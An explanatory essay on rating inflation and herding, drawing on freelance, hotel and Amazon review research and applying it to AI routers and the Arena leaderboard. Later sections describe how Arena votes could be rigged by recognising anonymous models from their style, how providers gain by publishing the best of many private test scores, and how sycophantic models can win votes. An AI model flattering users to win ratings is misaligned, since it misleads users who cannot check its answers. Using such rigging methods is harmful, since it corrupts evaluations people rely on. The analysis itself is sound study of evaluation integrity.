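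Filippas and colleagues got a similar answer from a simpler check, using 7,300 pairs of identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. The same words came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the total rise in ratings between those years. These figures are probably underestimates, because language inflates too, and employers start to call work "great" that they would once have called "good".

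oDesk also asked employers in private whether they would hire the freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who privately said "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Employers almost never did the opposite, praising a freelancer in private and marking them down in public. When the site later switched to a private score out of ten, the average private score fell over several months while public scores for the same jobs rose.

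In March 2015 the site began publishing the private scores. It showed only an average, updated after every five new ratings, so freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. These scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. At the rate Filippas and colleagues measured, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

### Why raters lower their standards

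Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by what a bad rating costs the person who gives it. A bad rating costs the freelancer future income, and the employer bears part of that cost. The freelancer may complain or refuse further work, or the employer may just feel guilty. After a bad job, the employer gives a false good rating if

b ≤ c·Δw

where b is what the employer gains from being honest, Δw is the pay that the freelancer loses because of a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels.

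The loss Δw depends on how honest other employers are. Suppose half of freelancers succeed 90% of the time, the other half 50% of the time, and a successful job is worth 1. If all employers rate honestly, a freelancer can expect to earn 0.76 after a good rating and 0.57 after a bad one, so Δw is 0.19. An employer who values honesty at 0.05 will then lie if they feel more than about a quarter of the loss. But as lying spreads, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of good work. If everyone lied, pay after a good rating would drop to 0.70 and Δw to 0.13. The smaller loss weakens the temptation to lie, so ratings may level off before every employer is lying.

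That calculation has only two grades, good and bad. With five stars, what counts as a bad rating can also change. Four stars was above average when the average was 3.74, but it put a freelancer well below most competitors once the average reached 4.85. An employer who thinks the work was decent then has to give five stars to avoid hurting the freelancer, which raises the average and makes four stars look even worse. On Uber, an extreme case, a driver averaging 4.6 risks losing access to the app.

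Guilt seems to matter more than fear of retaliation. Private scores on oDesk rose after the site began publishing them, even though freelancers couldn't identify who had given them. When Airbnb began revealing hosts' and guests' reviews simultaneously, so that neither could retaliate, the share of five-star reviews fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

As ratings bunched at the top, they became less informative. Assuming that freelancers' abilities remained equally spread out, Filippas and colleagues estimate that the share of variation in scores that differences between freelancers couldn't explain rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. In their 2019 paper, they warned that rating systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". In the journal version, *Reputation inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), they say more cautiously that ratings become less informative in the long run.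 The evidence fits the cautious wording better, because differences between freelancers still explained an estimated 30% of the variation in 2016.

### Rewording the scale

In *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2019) tested a remedy on the same freelance site. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the site added a private question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others chose from six words or phrases, two negative, one neutral and three positive, such as "Above Average" or "Best Freelancer I've Hired". In all, 66,755 clients submitted feedback.

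On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible, compared with at most 35.8% on the worded scales. The worded ratings were also more informative. Freelancers whom a client called the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to get another job from that client, compared with 1.18 times for freelancers with a top numerical score. Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of feeling dishonest, since calling a mediocre freelancer the best you've ever hired feels like a lie in a way that giving them five stars no longer does.

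Average scores on the worded scales did not rise noticeably during the 90 days, whereas the average numerical rating rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the three months after the site introduced numerical ratings in 2007. But scores did rise among clients who gave at least ten ratings during the trial, by perhaps a full point once a client had given 100. New wording may therefore work for years on people who rate occasionally but lose its effect sooner on those who rate often.

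Another option is to keep star ratings but give harsh raters more weight. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, compared the harshest quarter of Yelp's regular users with the most generous quarter. They repeatedly drew 20 raters from each group for each of 3,146 restaurants, and the harsh group was better at identifying the restaurants with a Yelp score of 4.5. The test used Yelp's average as the measure of quality, so it shows that harsh raters are good at predicting what diners in general will like, which may differ from how good the food is.

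### Does the same thing happen to AI ratings?

The main cause of rating inflation on oDesk is mostly absent with AI, because a chatbot user has no freelancer to feel guilty about and no retaliation to fear. Filippas and colleagues predict no inflation where a bad rating has no downside for the rater. They note that ratings of products such as films are lower on average and more spread out, and sometimes fall over time.

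Habit is one reason to expect some leniency anyway. In Garg and Johari's trial, clients gave top marks on a new numerical scale even though the question was private. On a worded scale, telling clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference: the average was 3.78 with the assurance and 3.76 without it. People seem to have learned that five stars means nothing went wrong, and they may rate chatbots the same way.

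The other reason is that chatbots behave a little like people. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of a travel site where guests left fewer bad reviews after hotels began replying, although the hotels had not improved. The guests may have become more aware that a person would read the review. A chatbot that apologises warmly for its mistakes could have a similar effect, though this is a guess.

Users' standards for AI could also rise. An answer that impressed people in 2023 may look poor beside one from a current model, so a model that never changes should get worse ratings as its rivals improve. If a router averages ratings over several years, an old model's average will still include high ratings for answers that users would now rate lower. Comparing only ratings from the same few weeks would avoid most of this problem, whether standards are rising or falling.

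Pairwise votes avoid rating inflation. A voter who loves both answers still has to pick one or declare a tie, and a win for one model is a loss for the other. If a tie counts as half a win, the average share of wins is always 50%. Arena scores depend only on these results, so more generous voters can't raise them all.

Leniency can affect pairwise ratings only through ties. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, excluding ties. If 10% of their matchups are ties, it leads by about 63 points on Arena's scale. If half are ties, the lead shrinks to about 35. Generous voters who call every pair of decent answers a tie would make models harder to tell apart, even though the average score stayed the same. Pairwise voting also does nothing to discourage flattery.

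### How often people rate chatbots, and how kindly

Very few people click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating for every two programmers. At that rate, hardly anyone would reach the 100 ratings at which the effect of Garg and Johari's wording wore off.

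The programmers expressed dissatisfaction with the assistant's previous answer in about 7% of turns and satisfaction in 1%. This makes sense, because users have to point out a mistake to get it fixed but don't need to say thank you. A router that inferred satisfaction from conversations like these would have many more complaints to learn from than eBay does.

Users of one older public chatbot gave nearly as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of the larger version liked 4.0% of its turns and disliked about 3%. When paid reviewers checked ratings of the smaller version, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which analyses conversations from the same chatbot's public release, reports 2.6% thumbs-up and 2.2% thumbs-down. Most of the dislikes were for nonsensical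 or off-topic answers, which anyone can spot. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, so a higher share of thumbs-up now would not by itself be evidence of inflation. Proving inflation would take years of ratings for an unchanged model, and no such record seems to be public.

Positive reactions also depend on the kind of conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in chats where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and they often came at a friendly goodbye. A model that mainly gets tax questions from a router would receive fewer hearts than one that gets wedding speeches, even if both were equally good. The router would need to compare models on the same kinds of request.

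Thumbs ratings do carry some information about whether people like a product. In Han and colleagues' data, users whose first-day thumbs-up share was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, while those whose thumbs-down share was 10 points higher had 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

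Individual ratings are very noisy. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) found no correlation in a chatbot competition between users' ratings of a conversation and the praise or criticism they had expressed during it. In a test described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on social chatbots, three people judged each pair of replies. Training improved a program's predictions by about four to six percentage points on pairs where all three agreed, but by at most about two and a half points when the researchers scored it against one randomly chosen judgement per pair.

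### What lenient ratings would do to a router

Stars are the AI rating format most prone to inflation, because the meaning of each grade can drift and scores can bunch at the top. Thumbs have only two grades, but lenient users can still give a thumbs-up when they are dissatisfied. The table shows how this would affect two hypothetical models, one that satisfies 80% of the users who rate it and one that satisfies 70%. The last column is the number of ratings each model needs before the gap between their thumbs-up rates is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

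| Dissatisfied users who give a thumbs-up | Better model's thumbs-up share | Worse model's thumbs-up share | Ratings needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | about 150 |
| Half | 90% | 85% | about 350 |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 97% | about 1,950 |

If users rate 0.6% of answers, a router must serve about 25,000 answers to collect 150 ratings and about 325,000 to collect 1,950. A large router could do this quickly for common requests. It would have difficulty collecting enough ratings for rare requests, such as questions about Portuguese inheritance law, and for new models that have had little traffic.

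eBay recovered some of the lost information by counting silence. Its researchers divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that buyers didn't rate. The average score fell from 99.3% to 64%, and the differences between sellers became much clearer. eBay then used this measure to rank search results for a random group of buyers, who were more likely to return and buy again than those who saw the usual results. This is close to what a router does, and it is good evidence that an intermediary can use ratings to send people to better sellers. But about 65% of eBay buyers leave a rating, so silence is a warning sign there. When users rate fewer than one answer in a hundred, silence is normal and reveals almost nothing about any particular answer.

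More data would not help if users were more lenient towards some models than others. Suppose users rate the better model in the table honestly, and it gets 80% thumbs-up. The worse model is so friendly that half of its dissatisfied users give it a thumbs-up anyway, so it gets 85%. The router would then rank the worse model higher, and more ratings would reinforce that ranking.

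## How earlier votes and exposure sway later ones

Most of the calculations so far treat each rating as one person's independent judgement, but later ratings and choices often follow earlier ones. This is called herding, and it can happen in two ways. The first is social influence, where people see what others thought and adjust their own rating. The second is exposure feedback, where a system shows people more of what has already scored well and so collects little information about the rest, even if users never see a score.

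### A random first vote

Counting votes can't show whether people copy each other, because comments with many up-votes may just be good. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor solved this problem by randomly giving some comments on a news site a fake first vote. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the site worked much like Reddit and that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Of these, 4,049 started with a fake up-vote and 1,942 with a fake down-vote, according to a press report republished by Observatório da Imprensa. The researchers left the rest alone for comparison.

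A fake up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to up-vote the comment, which would raise a normal rate of one reader in 20 to about one in 15. These comments ended with scores 25% higher than comments that received no fake vote. Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, writes that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

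At least part of the fake votes' effect came from changing people's opinions rather than attracting a different kind of voter. The fake votes did increase voting, but the team followed the same users across many comments and found little evidence that up-votes mainly drew in positive people.

Positive herding appeared in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". People may herd less when they can check the facts. That would explain the lack of herding in IT, but hardly in "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson, quoted by MIT News, asked whether subjectivity or emotion makes the difference, but the experiment doesn't settle the question.

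Most conversations with chatbots are private, so users have no earlier ratings of the same answer to follow. Other people's opinions are more likely to influence them through a model's reputation, such as its place on a leaderboard.

### Eight histories of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts examined what happens when such influence builds up across a whole market. They let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop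 eight times.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than in the group that chose independently. Which songs became hits also varied from world to world. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second run, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column sorted by downloads, and success became more unequal and less predictable. They attribute this to a stronger social signal. But sorting also puts the leading songs where people look first, so exposure may explain some of the change. A router restricts exposure further, because the user sees only the answer from the model it picked.

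*Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants in a similar music market. Researchers inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, though not all, the false popularity became real over time.

Herding is weaker in some markets. *Culling the herd* (2016), based on randomised experiments on a video-on-demand service, suggests that herding may affect ratings less when consumers can learn about a product's quality elsewhere. This explanation is tentative, but it fits the music results, because the bands were unknown to listeners.

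### What blind voting leaves in place

Arena's anonymous voting removes most social influence, but some may remain because a model can name itself in its answer or have a style that regular visitors recognise. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site began applying its filter for such identity leaks more consistently in January 2026. In March it reported that only the person who wrote a prompt could now vote on the resulting videos. Previously, members of Arena's Discord chat community could vote on each other's videos.

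Blind voting, which hides the models' names from voters, does not reduce exposure feedback, because voters still cannot choose a model the system never shows them.

Suppose a router has thousands of ratings showing that an established model satisfies 70% of users. A new model would satisfy 80%, but it has no ratings yet. The router gives the new model a short trial, then sends every request to the model with the higher average. Computer scientists call this rule greedy because it always picks the option that looks best at the moment. If only three of the new model's first five ratings are positive, its average is 60%, so it gets no more traffic. Without traffic it gets no more ratings, and its average stays at 60%.

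The table shows how often this would happen. The last column assumes that users rate 0.6% of answers, as in the Google coding logs.

| Ratings in the trial | Chance that the better newcomer fails | Answers needed to collect the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | about 830 |
| 20 | 9% | about 3,300 |
| 100 | 0.6% | about 16,700 |

A longer trial helps less when the models satisfy similar shares of users. If the newcomer satisfied 72% of users instead of 80%, it would still fail a trial of 100 ratings more than a quarter of the time.

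Errors that favour a new model are less serious. A model that satisfies only 60% of users would pass a five-rating trial about a third of the time, but it would then receive all the traffic, and further ratings would lower its average until the router switched back. Routing by ratings therefore tends to correct scores that start too high but preserve those that start too low. Muchnik and colleagues found the opposite for comments, where readers still saw the ones with a bad start and could vote them up.

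The example is what mathematicians call a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player learns only about the machine they play. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved the first general results on how greedy choice fails in such problems. They had online reviews in mind, where each customer picks what looks best and nobody experiments for the benefit of later customers. According to the summary of this research in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), the failures remain substantially likely even when the process starts with many samples of every option, or when people are modestly optimistic or pessimistic.

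### How routers can explore

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing a model that doesn't currently look best in order to learn about it. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, describes a router that gives each model a score for each request:

score = estimated quality + α × uncertainty − cost penalty

The uncertainty term is larger for models the router has rarely tried, so a new model can receive requests before it has a strong record. The number α controls how much weight the router gives to learning about models. If α is small and the established models have long records, the uncertainty term may not be enough to get a new model chosen, so the router also sends each new model 20 requests unconditionally.

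In simulations, a good and cheap new model gained a lasting share of traffic within about 142 requests in all 80 trials, and the router always rejected a bad one. Exploration took up about 1% of requests. But another AI model graded every answer in these simulations. If users rated only 0.6% of answers, 20 trial requests would have an 89% chance of producing no ratings. Taberner-Miller acknowledges that sparse and noisy human feedback remains untested.

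The same router was slow to send requests back to a model that had recovered. When the simulation made one model's answers about 18% worse, that model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50%. After its answers returned to normal, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. The router was built to discount old data and retry models it had rarely used, so a greedy router would probably have done worse.

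Other researchers try to make exploration cheaper:

- *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) reports that adding a new model to a router took between 211 and 2,200 observations of it, depending on the case. This is fewer than testing it on every training question would take, but still a lot if each observation has to be a human rating.
- *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes predicting how the models that the router didn't choose would have scored. Good predictions reduce the need to explore, but large errors can mislead the router.
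- Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that learns from ordinary logs, in which only one model answered each question, and corrects statistically for how the router chose it.

A router can also stop learning from its own traffic. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that can run in a frozen mode, using only what it learned before launch. Freezing prevents the router's choices from distorting its later data, but someone then has to test each new model separately.

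### When good models stay away

Fewer newcomers will enter a market if they expect to be ignored. Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, models a market in which firms pay to enter without knowing how good they are, and customers use ratings to choose among them. Struggling firms want more reviews, because good ones could lift them to the top, while successful firms want fewer, because they already sell all they can and could only lose their position. Ordinary rating systems do the opposite of what both want, because the firms with the most customers get the most reviews.

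Vellodi finds that customers can be better off if the platform stops collecting reviews of a firm once its rating is high enough. Some mediocre firms then keep high ratings they don't deserve, but the prospect of a secure position encourages more firms to enter. Customers gain more from the extra choice than they lose from the undeserved ratings.

Vellodi's result depends on fixed prices and on limits to how many customers each firm can serve. When prices can adjust, Vellodi finds that using all the reviews is best. AI providers can cut their prices, but that won't win them traffic from a router that uses only ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* shows that discounts can also make it harder for high-quality newcomers to stand out, because low-quality newcomers can use them to collect good ratings. Vellodi also assumes that a firm's quality never changes. Providers can update a model without telling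 anyone, so a router that stopped collecting ratings of its top model might not detect a decline in quality.

Arena's leaderboard gives new models a better chance than a router that always picks the highest-rated model would. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model and may show new and leading models more often. It then reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. With 1,000 votes against rivals of similar strength, a model's score has a margin of error of about ±22 points. That many votes can keep a good model from disappearing after a bad start, but they are too few to rank it precisely in a table where 39 points separated first place from 22nd.

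### Battles inside ordinary chats

Max became the default for all types of content in Arena's Direct Chat in May, according to Arena (2026). Conversations there normally produce no votes between models, but since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of them into battles between two randomly sampled models. The user votes and then returns to the direct chat, according to an Arena help page (2026).

Arena began counting these votes towards its leaderboards on 12 May 2026 and said it would gradually add those collected since March. The votes considerably increased the daily total and changed the mix of prompts, because the battles start mid-conversation and tend to involve longer, harder requests and more coding.

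Arena found two biases in the new votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena corrected both by adding terms to its statistical model. In the notation used earlier for Arena scores, the correction amounts to

P(left model i beats right model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri − L − S)/400))

where L is the advantage of being on the left. S is the advantage of sharing an organisation with the earlier turns, which counts for the left model if only that model has it, against it if only the right model does, and otherwise drops out. The software estimates L and S from the votes along with the models' scores. The changelog gives no sizes for them, but an S of 20 points, for example, would give the familiar organisation's model 53% of the votes against an equal rival.

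The advantage for the same organisation is a form of exposure feedback. If a router sends most conversations to one provider's models, that provider starts more battles with an advantage, and without a correction the resulting votes would strengthen its position. The cause of the advantage is unclear. Users may like a consistent style, or a model may continue more smoothly from text that a related model wrote. A related model may also be less likely to contradict the earlier answer, which would make the advantage partly a reward for agreement. Some of it could reflect real quality, if people choose the provider that is best for their kind of work. In that case the correction suits a general ranking but discards information that would help a router serve those users.

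Arena hasn't said publicly whether these votes also train Max. It says it updates the router periodically, but not which votes it uses or whether it applies the same corrections. Training on the converted chats could help Max. Arena samples the two models at random, so the votes would show how models perform on requests that Max would have sent elsewhere. Training on ratings of Max's own choices would carry more risk of reinforcing the lead of models it already favors.

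### When herding favours sycophancy

Herding amplifies whatever early raters rewarded, whether flattery or accuracy, so its effect depends on what those raters could judge and whether later users want the same things.

Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested the effect of earlier ratings with paid quizzes about celebrities. Participants could take a sure payment or choose one of two quizzes and earn money for correct answers. In one market, one quiz was easier for everybody. In the other, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Seeing earlier ratings raised participants' earnings in the first market but not in the second, where early participants' tastes influenced what later participants chose, even when it didn't suit them.

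Bohren and colleagues then tried withholding ratings until a quiz had five reviews. This made the outcome depend less on who came first, but it didn't raise earnings. Showing separate ratings from each age group raised earnings, and so did recommendations from an algorithm. Among participants matched to the right quiz, however, those who used the algorithm earned less than those who saw the separate ratings. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's training data, which covered only people who had chosen to take a quiz. A router that receives ratings only for the models it picks has much the same problem.

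Working code is like the easy quiz, because nearly every user prefers it and can recognise it. Early votes should then favour the more accurate model, and herding should mostly help it. Tone is more like the quizzes that divided the age groups. If a service's first users are programmers who like terse answers, a router may keep sending later users to a terse model when they would prefer more explanation. The early leader could then keep its lead without any general tendency towards sycophancy.

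Herding favours sycophancy when most users can't check the answers and slightly prefer the agreeable one. Herding is also likely to be strongest under these conditions, if *Culling the herd* is right that outside information protects ratings from it. A patient who can't judge a model's medical advice has more reason to trust its high rank than a programmer who can run the code it writes does.

Exploration doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse. Suppose an agreeable model would win 55% of votes against a more accurate one, and a router commits permanently to whichever leads after a fixed number of votes. The agreeable model leads 59% of the time after 5 votes, 69% after 25, and 84% after 101. With more votes, the accurate model is less likely to lead by luck.

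Asking users to choose between answers instead of grading them doesn't help much either. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a router that shows each user two answers and learns from the choice, partly because users may find it hard to grade an answer they can't verify. But such users may still choose the more flattering answer. Extra votes would help a router find the more accurate model for code, whereas for medical advice they may only make it more certain which model patients like.

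## How sellers and AI providers game ratings

Sellers and AI providers can also game their ratings, raising them without improving the product for its users. An AI provider can buy votes, publish a lucky score, or train a model to flatter people.

### Fake reviews of hotels, restaurants and gadgets

A good fake review looks like a real one, so economists have mostly searched for fakes indirectly. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, which accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. If one type of hotel gets unusually good reviews on TripAdvisor compared with Expedia, fakery is a likely reason. The two sites' users might also have different tastes, so the researchers adjusted for each hotel's class,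 age, location and facilities.

Small hotel owners are probably the most likely to post fake reviews. A fake review helps only one hotel, but an owner who gets caught can suffer at all of them, so owners with many hotels have more to lose. When an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

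The results fit this reasoning. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, when the average hotel had 37 five-star reviews. Competition also led hotels to post fake negative reviews of their neighbors. A hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more of these than an isolated hotel, when the average hotel had 30 one- and two-star reviews.

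*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had more close competitors. The method depends on Yelp's filter, which may miss skilful fakes and remove some honest reviews.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents the trade in fake reviews through direct observation of private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers offered a full refund to anyone who bought a product and gave it five stars, and about 15% added a cash payment. Research assistants browsed the groups for nine months and identified roughly 1,500 of the products.

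Almost none of the sellers had a well-known brand. When the researchers first saw them recruiting fake reviewers, their products had an average rating of 4.4, compared with 4.2 for rival products, though earlier fake reviews may have raised that average. Sales had typically been falling before then. Once recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5, but the ratings fell back within two to four weeks.

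Sales also rose. To test whether the fake reviews were responsible, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted many reviews at once. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions got no boost to their ratings, but otherwise behaved like the other sellers. Sellers whose fake reviews stayed up sold significantly more than they did. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on products in the sample, but it took more than 100 days on average, and most sellers had already benefited by then.

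Fake reviews on Amazon seem to mislead buyers. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, which suggests that buyers had expected something better. In theory, fake reviews could be fairly harmless if the sellers of good products bought most of them, because they would then work like advertising and help buyers find good products that few people had tried.

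He and colleagues also show why fakery suits cheap products. The refund costs the seller less than it seems, because Amazon passes most of the purchase price back to the seller. The number of extra genuine sales needed to pay for one fake review is

(1 − λ + c + t) / (λ − c)

where λ is the seller's margin as a share of the price, c is Amazon's commission, and t covers sales tax and the payment fee. With an 8% commission, a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales, while one that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. If the cheaper one is also the worse product, the worse product has more to gain from cheating.

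Attacks on rivals make less sense on Amazon than among hotels. The attacker has to pay full price for the rival's product, and the sales the rival loses may go to dozens of other sellers. A hotel is more likely to pick up the guests its neighbour loses.

### Fake ratings and fake votes for AI models

An AI provider could use the same trick on a router by posing as a customer and rating its own answers highly. Suppose running the model costs 40% of the price of an answer and the router keeps 5%. A fake rating then costs the provider 45% of the price of an answer, while each extra genuine request earns it 55%, so the fake rating pays for itself if it attracts one extra request. If the router picks the provider's model only one time in five, the provider must also pay for four answers from rivals, and the fake rating needs to attract about eight extra requests. The provider could also give those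 four answers a thumbs-down.

Eight extra requests is a low threshold when few users leave honest ratings. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as in the Google coding logs, one fake rating carries as much weight as the ratings from about 170 ordinary requests. These calculations omit the risk of getting caught, which deterred large hotel owners and should also worry a well-known AI company.

Voting on Arena is free, but the models are anonymous. Security researchers have described how an attacker could learn to recognise a model from its style or its answers to particular questions, then vote for it whenever it appears. The attacker could also vote against the models ranked just above it. The researchers' simulations suggest that a modest number of such votes can move a model up the ranking.

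If a model has won half of 3,000 genuine votes against equally strong rivals, about 60 fake wins would raise its win rate to 51% and add 7 points to its Arena score. That was the gap between first and second place in November 2026. A model with 30,000 votes would need about 600 fake wins for the same gain.

The attacker must also wait for the model to appear in their battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled Arena battles in early 2025 and found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of them. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. To cast 60 fake votes, an attacker would need about 180 battles at the 34% rate and about 1,800 at the 3.3% rate.

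In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The filter is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily. It should also catch someone who always votes for one company, but it may miss an attacker who uses many accounts and votes honestly in most battles. Arena's announcement did not include the number of votes removed.

### Publishing the best of many scores

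Providers can raise an Arena score more easily by testing several unreleased versions of a model and releasing only the one that scores best, and Arena's rules allow this. Singh and colleagues investigated the practice in a broader audit that drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March. Academic laboratories had none, and the paper concludes from this that Arena had told only some providers about private testing.

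Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than its rivals. Their interest is a reason to look closely at how they interpret the counts, though it doesn't invalidate the counts themselves.

A provider that tests many versions and publishes only the highest score would get an inflated score even if the versions were identical. An Arena score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck, and the standard error measures the typical size of that luck. With ten identical versions, the expected gain is 1.54 standard errors. The table converts this gain into points, treating each vote as a win or a loss against an equally strong model.

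| Identical versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

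Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were not meaningfully different. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a provider that can choose which score to publish benefits even from differences due to chance.

Arena's stronger argument is that the gain is small. It estimates that a provider would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Arena's figure is plausible, because the table gives 14 points for the same case and ties would lower that somewhat by making votes less noisy.

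Singh and colleagues suggest a much larger effect, but their numbers are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. For the first gain, the versions' scores would typically have to vary by about 65 points, and for the second by about 27. With 1,000 votes, the standard error due to luck is only about 11 points, so most of the variation would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily.

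Real differences between versions matter more than luck in the long run. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring version will score about 23 points above the average version. About 13 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes arrive, but the other 10 will last because voters really prefer that version.

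Arena considers private testing a benefit, since a good test should help providers find their best models. That is true if voters prefer a version because it is more accurate, but if they prefer it because it praises them, testing helps the provider find its most flattering model, and further votes will only confirm the choice.

### Who gets the data

Arena also shows providers what its visitors ask. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a provider whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of that model's data. A provider gets more data by testing more versions. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

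"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open, because the two open categories in the published study add up to 38.6%.

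Old Arena prompts can help a provider prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material. Arena data made up none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. Another AI model compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

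| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. The Arena data therefore made the model better at answering the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without making it more knowledgeable.

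Arena objected, fairly, that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result can't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The copy trained without Arena data was also a weak starting point, and a leading provider with years of user conversations might gain much less. The researchers expect such a provider to gain more, because they made little effort to optimise the training and large companies have more data. The experiment doesn't settle which is right.

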